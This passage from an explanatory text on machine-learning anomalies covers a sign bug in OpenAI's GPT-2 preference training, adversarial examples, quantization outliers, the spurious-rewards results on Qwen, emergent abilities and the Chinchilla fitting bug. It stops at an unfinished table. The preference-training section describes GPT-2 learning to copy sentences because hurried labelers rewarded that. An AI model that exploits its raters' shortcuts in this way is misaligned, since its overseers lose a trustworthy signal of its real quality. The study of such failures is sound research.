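Researchers use "bug" for both programming errors and problems that occur when the program is correct, such as a defect in what the model has learned or an unwanted side effect of how people build models. The difference matters when explaining an anomaly, because correcting the code removes a programming error but not a defect that correct code produces every time.

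### A reversed sign

In 2019, a programming error at OpenAI produced a language model that wrote fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how this happened. They were training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on tasks such as continuing passages from books in a positive tone. People compared four continuations at a time and picked the best one. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then trained GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly. Training for the score alone tends to produce incoherent text, so they subtracted a penalty:

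$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}.$$

Here $r$ is the score for continuation $y$ of passage $x$, $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to $y$, and $\rho$ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The penalty is large for text that the original model would rarely write, which keeps GPT-2 close to natural language.

While reorganizing their code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually lead to gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. As a result, the model learned to write the text with the lowest scores while staying close to natural language, which corresponds to training on $-r$ with the penalty intact. The table shows why this matters, using invented scores and $\beta = 0.1$.

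| Continuation | Score $r$ | Log ratio | Intended reward | Everything reversed | Only the score reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Obscene but fluent | −3 | 3 | −3.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 40 | −5.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |

A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code reversed the score based on human ratings but not the rest of the reward, so the model's best strategy was to write good English that people hated. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else. If the bug had reversed the whole reward, gibberish would have earned the most, and anyone who looked at the output would have known that something was broken. The team was asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving labelers a way to stop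 training, like the cord Toyota's workers can pull to stop the production line.

The model had really learned the behaviour, even though the code was wrong. The case also showed that this kind of training can push a model towards what people dislike as effectively as towards what they like, and that a single sign can determine the direction. It is less puzzling than emergent misalignment, however, because the training directly rewarded the text the model later wrote.

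Another surprise in the same project was that GPT-2 learned to copy when the team trained it to summarize. It copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news articles and 71% of the time for Reddit posts. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit, but the team disagreed with them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that labelers wanted to work quickly, and checking whether a summary is copied is quick. The copying involved no programming error, and correcting the code would not have helped because GPT-2 had learned what the labelers rewarded.

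### Adversarial examples

The best-known defect in what networks learn is their weakness to adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that Humayun's group used to look for delayed robustness. Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, found them by accident. According to his co-author Ian Goodfellow, Szegedy was using a network's gradient to turn a picture of one object into another, and expected to see the picture change. Instead, the network's answer changed even though the picture looked the same.

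In an interview with Scale AI, a company that labels data, Szegedy dates the discovery of adversarial examples to 2011 and says the examples then lay in his drawer "for more than a year, or almost two years", which he blames on his own laziness. A colleague, Wojciech Zaremba, suggested a joint paper on odd properties of networks. Other contributors dropped out because they thought their material wasn't interesting enough, which left adversarial examples as the main subject. As with double descent, the observation came well before anyone treated it as an important finding, but the delay was shorter and largely due to one person.

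The paper that came out of this, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turns the accident into a method. For an image $x$ and a wrong answer $l$, they look for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network $f$ give that answer:

$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l,$$

with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to find, so they approximate it by minimizing the size of the change plus the network's loss on the wrong answer. With AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, they altered photographs of various objects until the network classified them as ostriches. The average change was 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 steps in which computers usually store brightness.

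Random noise is far less harmful than changes chosen to fool the network. On handwritten digits, chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel were enough to make a network get every digit wrong. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise of size 1 instead, people could hardly read the digits, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Testing only with random noise would have made networks seem very robust.

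Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the exact changes were an accident of one training run, as they thought it natural to expect. They split the 60,000 training digits in half and trained networks on each half. Changes designed for a network trained on one half produced an error rate of 5.9% in a network trained on the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The two networks had different starting weights and no training images in common, so a fluke of one run or a peculiarity of one training set cannot explain the result. The size of the changes alone cannot explain it either, since noise of the same size caused fewer errors.

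Szegedy and colleagues did not explain the effect. They suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, extremely rare in a random sample but close to every point. They said they did not deeply understand how often such examples occur.

### Bugs or features?

Many researchers at first treated adversarial examples as aberrations that better training would remove. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they often come from patterns in the data that really do help to classify new images. They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an image into a number. If the right answer $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the feature is useful when $y f(x)$ is positive on average:

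$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an opponent has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Suppose a faint texture has a value $f(x)$ of $+1$ in cat photographs and $-1$ in dog photographs, and an invisible change to the pixels can shift that value by 3. If the label $y$ is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, then $y f(x)$ is 1 on normal photographs, so the texture predicts the label very well. But an attacker can lower the value in a cat photograph to $-2$, and a network that relies on the texture will then classify the cat as a dog. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage the network from using such features.

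To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, altered each one slightly so that an existing network would assign it to a different class, and labelled it with that class. A photograph of a cat, for example, might be labelled "deer". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the normal photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. If the alterations had exploited only meaningless quirks of the old network, the new one should have done no better than guessing.

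In a harder version, the researchers gave all images of a given class the same wrong label, so that every cat was labeled a deer. A network that learned the visible shapes would then call a normal cat a deer and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have relied to a large extent on patterns that people can't see.

The harder version also answers an objection that Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised about the random labels. Small alterations can add a faint trace of visible features from the new class, and Goh attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to such traces. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that with fixed wrong classes the visible features point firmly to the original class, so a faint trace can't account for the result.

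Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples fool the network they target but rarely fool others. He altered each image so that one network would give a chosen wrong answer while ten other networks still gave the right one. These alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Alterations made in the usual way fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

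He then repeated the mislabelled training with his own images. The new network classified only 2.5% of normal photographs correctly, and for 75.9% of them it gave the shifted answer, such as "deer" for a cat. It had learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels, as a person would. His alterations contained no useful information about the classes, so they were bugs, meaning that they exploited flaws in one particular network.

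Nakkiran also built a case in which nothing in the data explains the weakness. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve it even if an opponent changes every pixel by 0.9. But when he trained an image network until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so overfitting caused the weakness and early stopping would have prevented it.

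The two sides hardly disagree about these results. Engstrom and colleagues wrote that they had never meant to claim that "adversarial examples cannot be bugs", although their title suggests it. They argued that removing the bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples while networks also rely on useful but fragile features. They added that Nakkiran's images support their proposed link between such features and transfer, since other networks are not fooled by his alterations and learn nothing from them.

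The definition of a non-robust feature is still disputed. Nakkiran considers it empty because every dataset has some features that meet it, and Ilyas and colleagues concede that it doesn't fully match the intuitive idea. Engstrom and colleagues say that networks trained on the fixed wrong labels follow the hidden patterns more than the visible ones, but this depends on the attack. Nakkiran repeated the experiment with the usual alterations and found this to be true when he limited their total size (33.2% against 27.3%), but not when he limited the change to each pixel (23.7% against 40.4%).

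### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with mislabelled pictures and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. They then measured how many adversarial examples are of Nakkiran's kind. For each example, they measured how much the alteration changed the outputs of four other networks, and divided that by the typical difference in outputs between normal photographs of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the other networks also detect a different object, so the alteration has changed real features of the data, while a value near 0 suggests a flaw specific to the network under attack.

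For attacks on CIFAR-10 that could change each pixel by up to 3 steps out of 255, 39.6% of the successful examples had a value below 0.1. The share fell to 14.5% at 5 steps and 0.2% at 8 steps. So weak attacks often exploit blind spots, while stronger ones almost always change useful features. The value depends on the assumption that networks with different seeds learn much the same features. Crawford and colleagues think there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds of example.

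The two kinds of example differed in two other ways. The model gave the correct answer for 85.7% of the examples designed not to transfer once they were randomly flipped, cropped or rotated, but it still gave the wrong answer for 95.1% of ordinary examples. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, reduced the share of blind spots at 3 steps from 39.6% to 16.2%, but it did not make the useful but fragile features any harder to manipulate. Blind spots and fragile features therefore probably have different causes.

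Adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images with their correct labels, partly protects against both. Crawford and colleagues report that it raised accuracy under an 8-step attack from 0.7% to 61.6%. It also lowered accuracy on normal photographs from 94.1% to 87.8%, as one would expect if the network has to give up some useful features.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another cause: superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap slightly. Suppose 200 features each overlap with the "ostrich" feature by 0.05. If an attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the ostrich feature rises by $200 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 1$, although each change is small. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a network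 easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to estimate superposition indirectly.

This explanation may be compatible with the one from Ilyas and colleagues. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space. In an artificial dataset where the researchers knew which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those. Gorton and Lewis say there is still no consensus on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples. Adversarial examples have nevertheless counted as a phenomenon since 2013, because they occur in many networks and datasets and recur with other random seeds.

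### Outliers in large language models

Some problems come from a model's internal computations rather than from a programming error or a weakness in its answers. In 2022, Tim Dettmers and his co-authors published LLM.int8(), a method that reduces the memory large language models need by running them with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Simple 8-bit compression worked for smaller models but failed badly at about 6.7 billion parameters and above. The researchers traced the failure to a few extremely large values among the activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input.

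A common way to compress a list of numbers is to divide each by the largest absolute value in the list, multiply by 127 and round to the nearest whole number. Reversing these steps recovers the numbers. The table uses values from Dettmers's example, first without an outlier and then with an outlier of −67.

| Original | Recovered without the outlier | Recovered with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
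| −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
| −2.11 | −2.11 | −2.11 |
| −67.00 | (absent) | −67.00 |

Without the outlier, the step between neighbouring values is $2.11/127$, or about 0.017. The outlier increases it to $67/127$, or about 0.53, so the small numbers are rounded to 0 or 0.53 and lose most of their information. After several layers, mostly noise remains. Giving each list its own scale doesn't help, because at this size the outliers affect about 75% of the positions in a text.

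A model with 6.7 billion parameters produces about 150,000 outliers for each text it processes, but they are all in the same 6 dimensions of its internal activity. LLM.int8() uses 16-bit numbers for these dimensions and 8-bit numbers for the other 99.9% of values, and the compressed models perform as well as the originals.

The outliers appear well before models reach 6.7 billion parameters, and Dettmers found some even in models with 125 million. Between 2.7 and 6 billion, about 60% of the layers had their outliers in the same dimension, and at around 6.7 billion all of them did. The largest values then grew quickly, from about 15 in a 6-billion model to about 60 in a 13-billion one. He reports that the growth is smooth when measured against how well a model predicts text instead of its parameter count. The failure of 8-bit compression looks sudden partly because the rounding does little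 harm until the outliers are large and present almost everywhere.

Dettmers suggests that models use these dimensions to cancel features that are irrelevant in a given context. He says this part of his account is more speculative than the paper. He also advises researchers not to generalize from models below 6.7 billion parameters to larger ones, because the two behave so differently.

In 2023, Arash Ahmadian and colleagues found that the outliers depend heavily on training choices, including weight decay strength and the 16-bit number format. With suitable choices, they trained models of up to 52 billion parameters that lost very little performance when compressed to 8 bits. The threshold at 6.7 billion parameters therefore applies only to models trained in a particular way.

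Part of the reason is attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different words. At each word, an attention head assigns weights to that word and the earlier ones. A softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so the head can't give them all zero weight, even when none of the words is relevant. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues reported that language models put much of this weight on the first few words of a text, whatever those words are. They called these words attention sinks.

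Suppose an attention head assigns a score of 10 to the first of ten words and 0 to the others. The first word then gets 99.96% of the weight. If that word also contributes almost nothing to the head's output, the head has almost no effect. But this requires very large differences between scores, and Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks develop outliers to produce them. When the researchers changed the attention operation so that a head could output zero without such large differences, the outliers became much smaller.

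Later work supports the connection. In 2025, Zihan Qiu and colleagues added a gate after the attention operation. The gate can scale a head's output to nearly zero, and models trained with it had far weaker attention sinks and smaller extreme activations. Many groups have observed outliers and attention sinks in many models, but both effects depend on design choices that researchers can change.

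## Surprising results that were artefacts, wholly or in part

In May 2025, researchers reported that a language model's score on a standard test rose by about 20 points after they trained it on mathematics problems with random rewards. The result was at least as strange as adversarial examples and outliers, which other groups kept finding when they looked for them, but much of it did not hold up under the same scrutiny.

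### Rewards at random

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several answers to a problem, and a program compares each final result with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used a common algorithm called GRPO, with 16 answers to each problem. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

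$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and then makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

Other groups had already reported large gains from training on a single problem, or without any answer key. Shao's group wanted to know how little information a reward needs to contain, so they replaced the answer key with worse and worse substitutes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics version of Alibaba's Qwen, for 300 steps and tested it on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

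| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (half of all answers) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues planned the experiment but did not expect random rewards to help. "Our findings shocked us", they wrote in their first blog post. On average, random rewards do not push the model in any direction, even when most of the rewarded answers are right. GRPO subtracts the average reward, so in that case most of the penalized answers are right too.

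The reported gains changed early on. Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's 14 authors, gave gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, published on Interconnects alongside the paper on 27 May. The paper's June version has 21.4 and 29.1, and Shao and colleagues kept those figures when they revised it in February 2026.

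### Why other models didn't improve

The first release already included results that limited the claim. Shao's group trained eight more models, and the random and wrong rewards almost never helped the six from outside the Qwen family, several of which got worse.

To find out why, they read the models' answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, which it couldn't run, and then predicted the output. It solved 60.9% of the problems when it used code and about 28% when it didn't. (The paper also gives 29% and 35% for accuracy without code, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) After training with random rewards, it used code in as many as 95.6% of its answers. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, this change alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

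Other models lacked this useful habit. The Llama models wrote no code. One version of OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

The group then tested whether code was responsible by forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose to 64.4%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another test, the format reward stopped working when it was given only to answers without Python. Rewards for wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score under the same restriction, so code can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues presented the use of code as a case study and noted that training also encouraged less repetition.

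### Problems the model had seen before

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the test problems. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B managed 3.8% and 2.4%. In one example, a related Qwen model was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It correctly supplied the rest, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and answered 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems in a set released in 2025, after the model.

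This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show that contamination caused the gain. To test that, Wu's group generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. Performance collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded and right ones penalized.

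Wu's group concluded that contamination was the main cause, but long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways besides being new. The original paper's appendix already contained a closer comparison. On AIME 2024, an American competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, the rewards that didn't use the answer key changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. In Wu's completion test, the model could finish 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. Because the two competitions have the same format, this comparison supports Wu's conclusion better than the arithmetic does, though each competition has only 30 problems.

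The model may not have memorized the exact problems. Shao's group found that it stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in well-known problems, but stopped using code when they retold a problem as a different story. Lambert suggested in Interconnects that Alibaba had trained it on near-copies of the test problems with different numbers, though he added that nobody can be sure without seeing the training data. If he is right, the model's use of code and the contamination could have the same source. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) gives memorized answers a larger role, proposing that random rewards make the model retrieve them instead of reasoning.

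### A low starting score

A third group, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, questioned the 49.4% starting score. Within two weeks of the first release, they compared the scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including Shao's, with the official scores for the same models and with a standardized evaluation. Most of the papers reported too low a starting score, and in several the trained model's reported score was below what the untrained model scored when properly tested. The group blamed ordinary details such as the answer format, the sampling settings and how the program extracted the final answer.

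Their comparison gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a starting score of about 64%. From that baseline, random rewards added about 6 points and correct rewards about 14. These gains may be understated, because an evaluation that adds 15 points to the original model's score might also add some to the trained models' scores. A fair test would evaluate the original and trained models in the same way.

Other results strengthen the objection. The Python sentence brought the model to 64.4% without training. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group reported that an irrelevant prompt could add 19.4 points compared with Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. The paper describes such a prompt as meaningless placeholder text. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text that normally surrounds a user's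 question, greatly lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to the template. A model that gains about 20 points from placeholder text was clearly performing below its ability, so almost any training that changed how it answered might have helped.

### Is there a real effect underneath?

Shao's group thought that one part of the result was real and came from the training algorithm. GRPO makes several updates from the same batch of answers, so it limits how far they can move the probability of any word. It compares the new probability with the old one,

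$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}},$$

and stops pushing in the current direction once $\rho$ leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. This is called clipping. A word with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, after a small increase. For a word with a probability of 0.85 the limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore holds back rare words more than common ones, and over many random updates the model may drift towards whatever it already tends to write. For this model, that would be code.

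To test the idea, the group removed clipping in three ways. Accuracy rose by about 21 points with clipping but did not improve robustly without it. Some runs without clipping did improve a lot, depending on the seed, so the group could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from only a few runs.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler setting, where a program chooses repeatedly between two options that are equally good on average. When trained with GRPO, the program drifted towards the option it was more likely to choose at the start. This did not happen with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. The experiment has no benchmark that could be contaminated, so GRPO does seem to have this bias. It is less clear whether the bias is large enough to explain Qwen's gain.

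Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping does not explain the gains from random rewards. In their runs with the same model as Shao's group, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose with clipping turned off and sometimes fell with it on. They also calculated that the random push from the rewards was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because random pushes mostly cancel. Their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a constant bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a bias 17 times smaller would catch up after about 300 steps, which is how long Shao's group trained.

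Chen's group proposed that strong models benefit from random rewards and weak ones don't. Suppose that $n_c$ of $G$ answers are right. Compared with correct rewards, random rewards cost the right answers an average of

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

in total reward above the mean. With 16 answers, this is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. But the same expression also gives everything that the right answers would have gained from correct rewards, so on average random rewards leave them with nothing. The formula can explain why a strong model suffers less harm and trains more smoothly. It doesn't explain why the model improves.

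The best evidence from Chen's group comes from outside the Qwen family. A version of Llama trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps with random rewards and no clipping, before training collapsed. It also improved with clipping. The group took this as evidence that contamination was not the cause, but they also reported that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 showed contamination on MATH-500. A better argument against contamination is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller and possibly contaminated model, didn't gain as much, although Shao's group had seen it improve slowly.

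*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) extends the effect to OLMo-2, where Shao's group had found no benefit. One partly trained version's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The prompts in this experiment contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens (word-pieces) in place of the problem, so training can't have worked by reinforcing memorized answers to the training problems. However, the starting score was so low that the model may mainly have learned to answer in a usable form.

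By 2026 Shao's group had become more cautious. The first version of their paper left the mechanism to future work, but the ICML version, *Spurious Rewards*, gives clipping as the main explanation and says that random rewards can produce large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". It recommends using random rewards as a control, since a new method that doesn't beat them may not be teaching the model anything. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, treats clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and leaves the question open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

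The result is best classed as partly an artefact. The 21-point gain is mostly an artefact of a familiar test and a low starting score, so it is weak evidence that a model can learn mathematics from noise. The drift towards existing habits is probably real, though its size in language models is uncertain. The check on other models was available from the first day, and the comparison of starting scores followed within two weeks. The test with incomplete problems came in July, though anyone could have run it on Qwen's model before the experiment.

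### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some surprising results come from clean, correct data. In June 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected many tasks on which small language models did no better than chance while large ones did well. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. GPT-3's accuracy on short arithmetic problems, for example, stayed near zero in the smaller versions and jumped at 13 billion parameters. This worried people who wanted to predict what the next model could do, because extrapolating from the small models would have led them to expect failure.

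Ten months later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued that the jump usually comes from the scoring rule. Suppose that an answer is $L$ tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^L$. For ten tokens this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
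|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The middle column falls steadily as the model improves, while the last column stays close to zero and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it appears to have no ability at all.

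Schaeffer and his colleagues checked this by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic answers according to how many tokens were wrong, and most of the suddenness disappeared. When they used many more questions, even the smaller models got some answers entirely right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities came from just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough measure. Levi makes much the same objection to grokking.

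Wei's group had partly anticipated the argument. They warned in their paper that exact matching could make gradual progress look like a jump, but called this an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and errors can't accumulate over many tokens. Wei later added that for many tasks the strict measure is the one people care about, because a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. This is a fair point about usefulness, since a model that goes from 11% to 60% of answers right has become useful to someone who needs whole answers, even if its accuracy per token rose smoothly.

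The formula $p^L$ also takes $p$ as given. It doesn't explain why a model gets better at individual tokens, or show whether $p$ itself always rises smoothly. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted test performance against training loss instead of model size. On several benchmarks, models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even when they used a measure that gives partial credit. This suggests that some abilities do have a threshold.

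Schaeffer and another group of co-authors returned to multiple-choice tests the same year. They found that the probability a model gives to the right option improves fairly predictably with scale. Whether the model picks that option also depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong option, which is much harder to predict. So a smooth measure doesn't necessarily make the reported score predictable.

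The sharpness of the jump is largely an artefact when long answers must match exactly, although the underlying improvement is real. It is less clear whether this holds for multiple-choice tests. Scoring the same answers by a second rule exposed the problem, and Wei's group could in principle have done that for every task whose outputs they had.

### A curve fit that stopped too early

A plain programming error lay behind a less famous oddity. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a paper on how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. It is usually known by the name of the model they built, Chinchilla. One of their three methods fitted the formula

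$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

to the losses $L$ of several hundred models, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.

In April 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI pointed out that the confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. The interval for one exponent ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. They calculated that such precision would have taken more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so these were about 35 times too narrow.

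Besiroglu's group didn't have the original data, so they recovered about 240 points from a graph in the Chinchilla paper and refitted the formula. Their curve matched the points well, but the published one didn't. The Chinchilla team then found the cause, a silent bug that had gone unnoticed for two years. Their program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting routine stopped before it reached the best fit.

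The faulty fit had little effect on the paper's main advice. For Chinchilla's compute budget, it gave an optimal model size of about 40 billion parameters, while the other two methods gave more than 60 billion, and the team built a model with 70 billion. The corrected fit gives just over 70 billion. The disagreement between the three methods had been in print since 2022, but it was small enough to look like ordinary uncertainty.

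## How researchers test whether an anomaly is real

Besiroglu's group needed only a rough calculation from published numbers to see that something was wrong with the Chinchilla fit. Other checks take months, so it makes sense to do the quick ones first and continue only if the anomaly remains. The table lists nine checks, roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | What it can exclude | What it usually misses |
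|---|---|---|
| Read the raw outputs and data | Bugs and artefacts that are visible in examples | Flukes, and errors that leave normal-looking outputs |
| Train with new seeds | Flukes | Bugs and artefacts |
| Compare with a simple baseline | Artefacts of an easy test | Bugs that affect only the main run |
| Run a control | The cause that the control removes | Any cause that both runs share |
| Use another measure | Artefacts of scoring | Contamination, and bugs in training |
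| Try another model family and new data | Artefacts of one model or dataset | Bugs in shared code |
| Have someone rewrite the code | Bugs in the original program | Bugs in a shared library, and flawed data |
| Find a minimal setting | Bugs and artefacts in the parts removed | Whether the large version has the same cause |
| Test a new prediction from a mechanism | Most remaining errors | Other mechanisms that predict the same thing |

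### From an hour of reading to months of work

The gull researcher, whose network's accuracy jumped from 71% to 93% overnight, should start by looking at the 220 additional photographs it now classifies correctly. She can pick 30 of them at random and search the training data for copies. If a tenth of the newly correct photographs had copies there, her sample would include at least one with probability $1-0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. A brief look at the outputs would also have been enough to stop OpenAI's run with the reversed reward, because the model was producing explicit text.

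Researchers can check whether an anomaly is a fluke by repeating the run with new random seeds. If chance produced the anomaly in one run out of ten, three new runs would all show it only one time in a thousand. Ruling out an effect takes many more runs. An effect that occurs with one seed in twenty would be absent from five new runs 77% of the time, and a researcher would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

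Researchers can test an apparent ability against a simple baseline, which is a method too crude to have that ability. Suppose a researcher has trained a network to tell two species apart in photographs. If a classifier trained only on the average colour of each photograph reaches 90% accuracy, the photographers probably found one species on sand and the other on grass, so the network may have learned to recognize sand.

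A control removes the suspected cause and keeps everything else the same, as when Betley's team replaced the insecure code in its training data with secure code. If fixing a suspected bug makes an anomaly disappear, the researcher should also put the bug back and see whether the anomaly returns. Otherwise, she could credit the fix when the cause was something else that changed at the same time, such as an updated library.

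A researcher who has saved the network's probabilities for every photograph can score them by another measure with almost no extra work. If she kept only the accuracy, she may have to train the network again.

Researchers can test another model family on new data to check whether the effect depends on one model's training data. When Wu's group gave Qwen freshly generated arithmetic problems, they changed the data but not the model family. Models from different companies may still have been trained on the same web pages, so a second family isn't always an independent test.

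The best test for a bug is to have someone else write the program again from a written description, without looking at the original. If the second person reuses the original evaluation script, the new program will have any bug that was in that script. Two separately written programs can also share a silent bug in a library they both use.

A minimal setting is the smallest model, dataset and program that still produce the effect. If a researcher's program differs from a plain one in sixteen ways and one of them is responsible, she can find it in four runs by switching off half of the remaining candidates each time. The search takes longer if the effect needs two of the differences together. Bugs are easier to find in a small program, and a simple enough model can be solved exactly, as linear regression was for double descent. However, the small version may produce a different effect that looks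 the same.

The most demanding check is to work out a mechanism and use it to predict an effect nobody has seen, as Varma's group did with ungrokking. A bug might produce the original curve, but it would be unlikely to also produce a second effect that researchers had predicted from a theory of learning. If the prediction fails, the anomaly may still be real and the proposed mechanism wrong.

### How much each check is worth

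The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers notice 1,000 anomalies, of which 50 are real effects and 950 are errors. Before any checking, each anomaly has a 5% chance of being real. Suppose also that 95% of real effects and 20% of errors pass each check.

| Independent checks passed | Real effects left | Errors left | Chance that a survivor is real |
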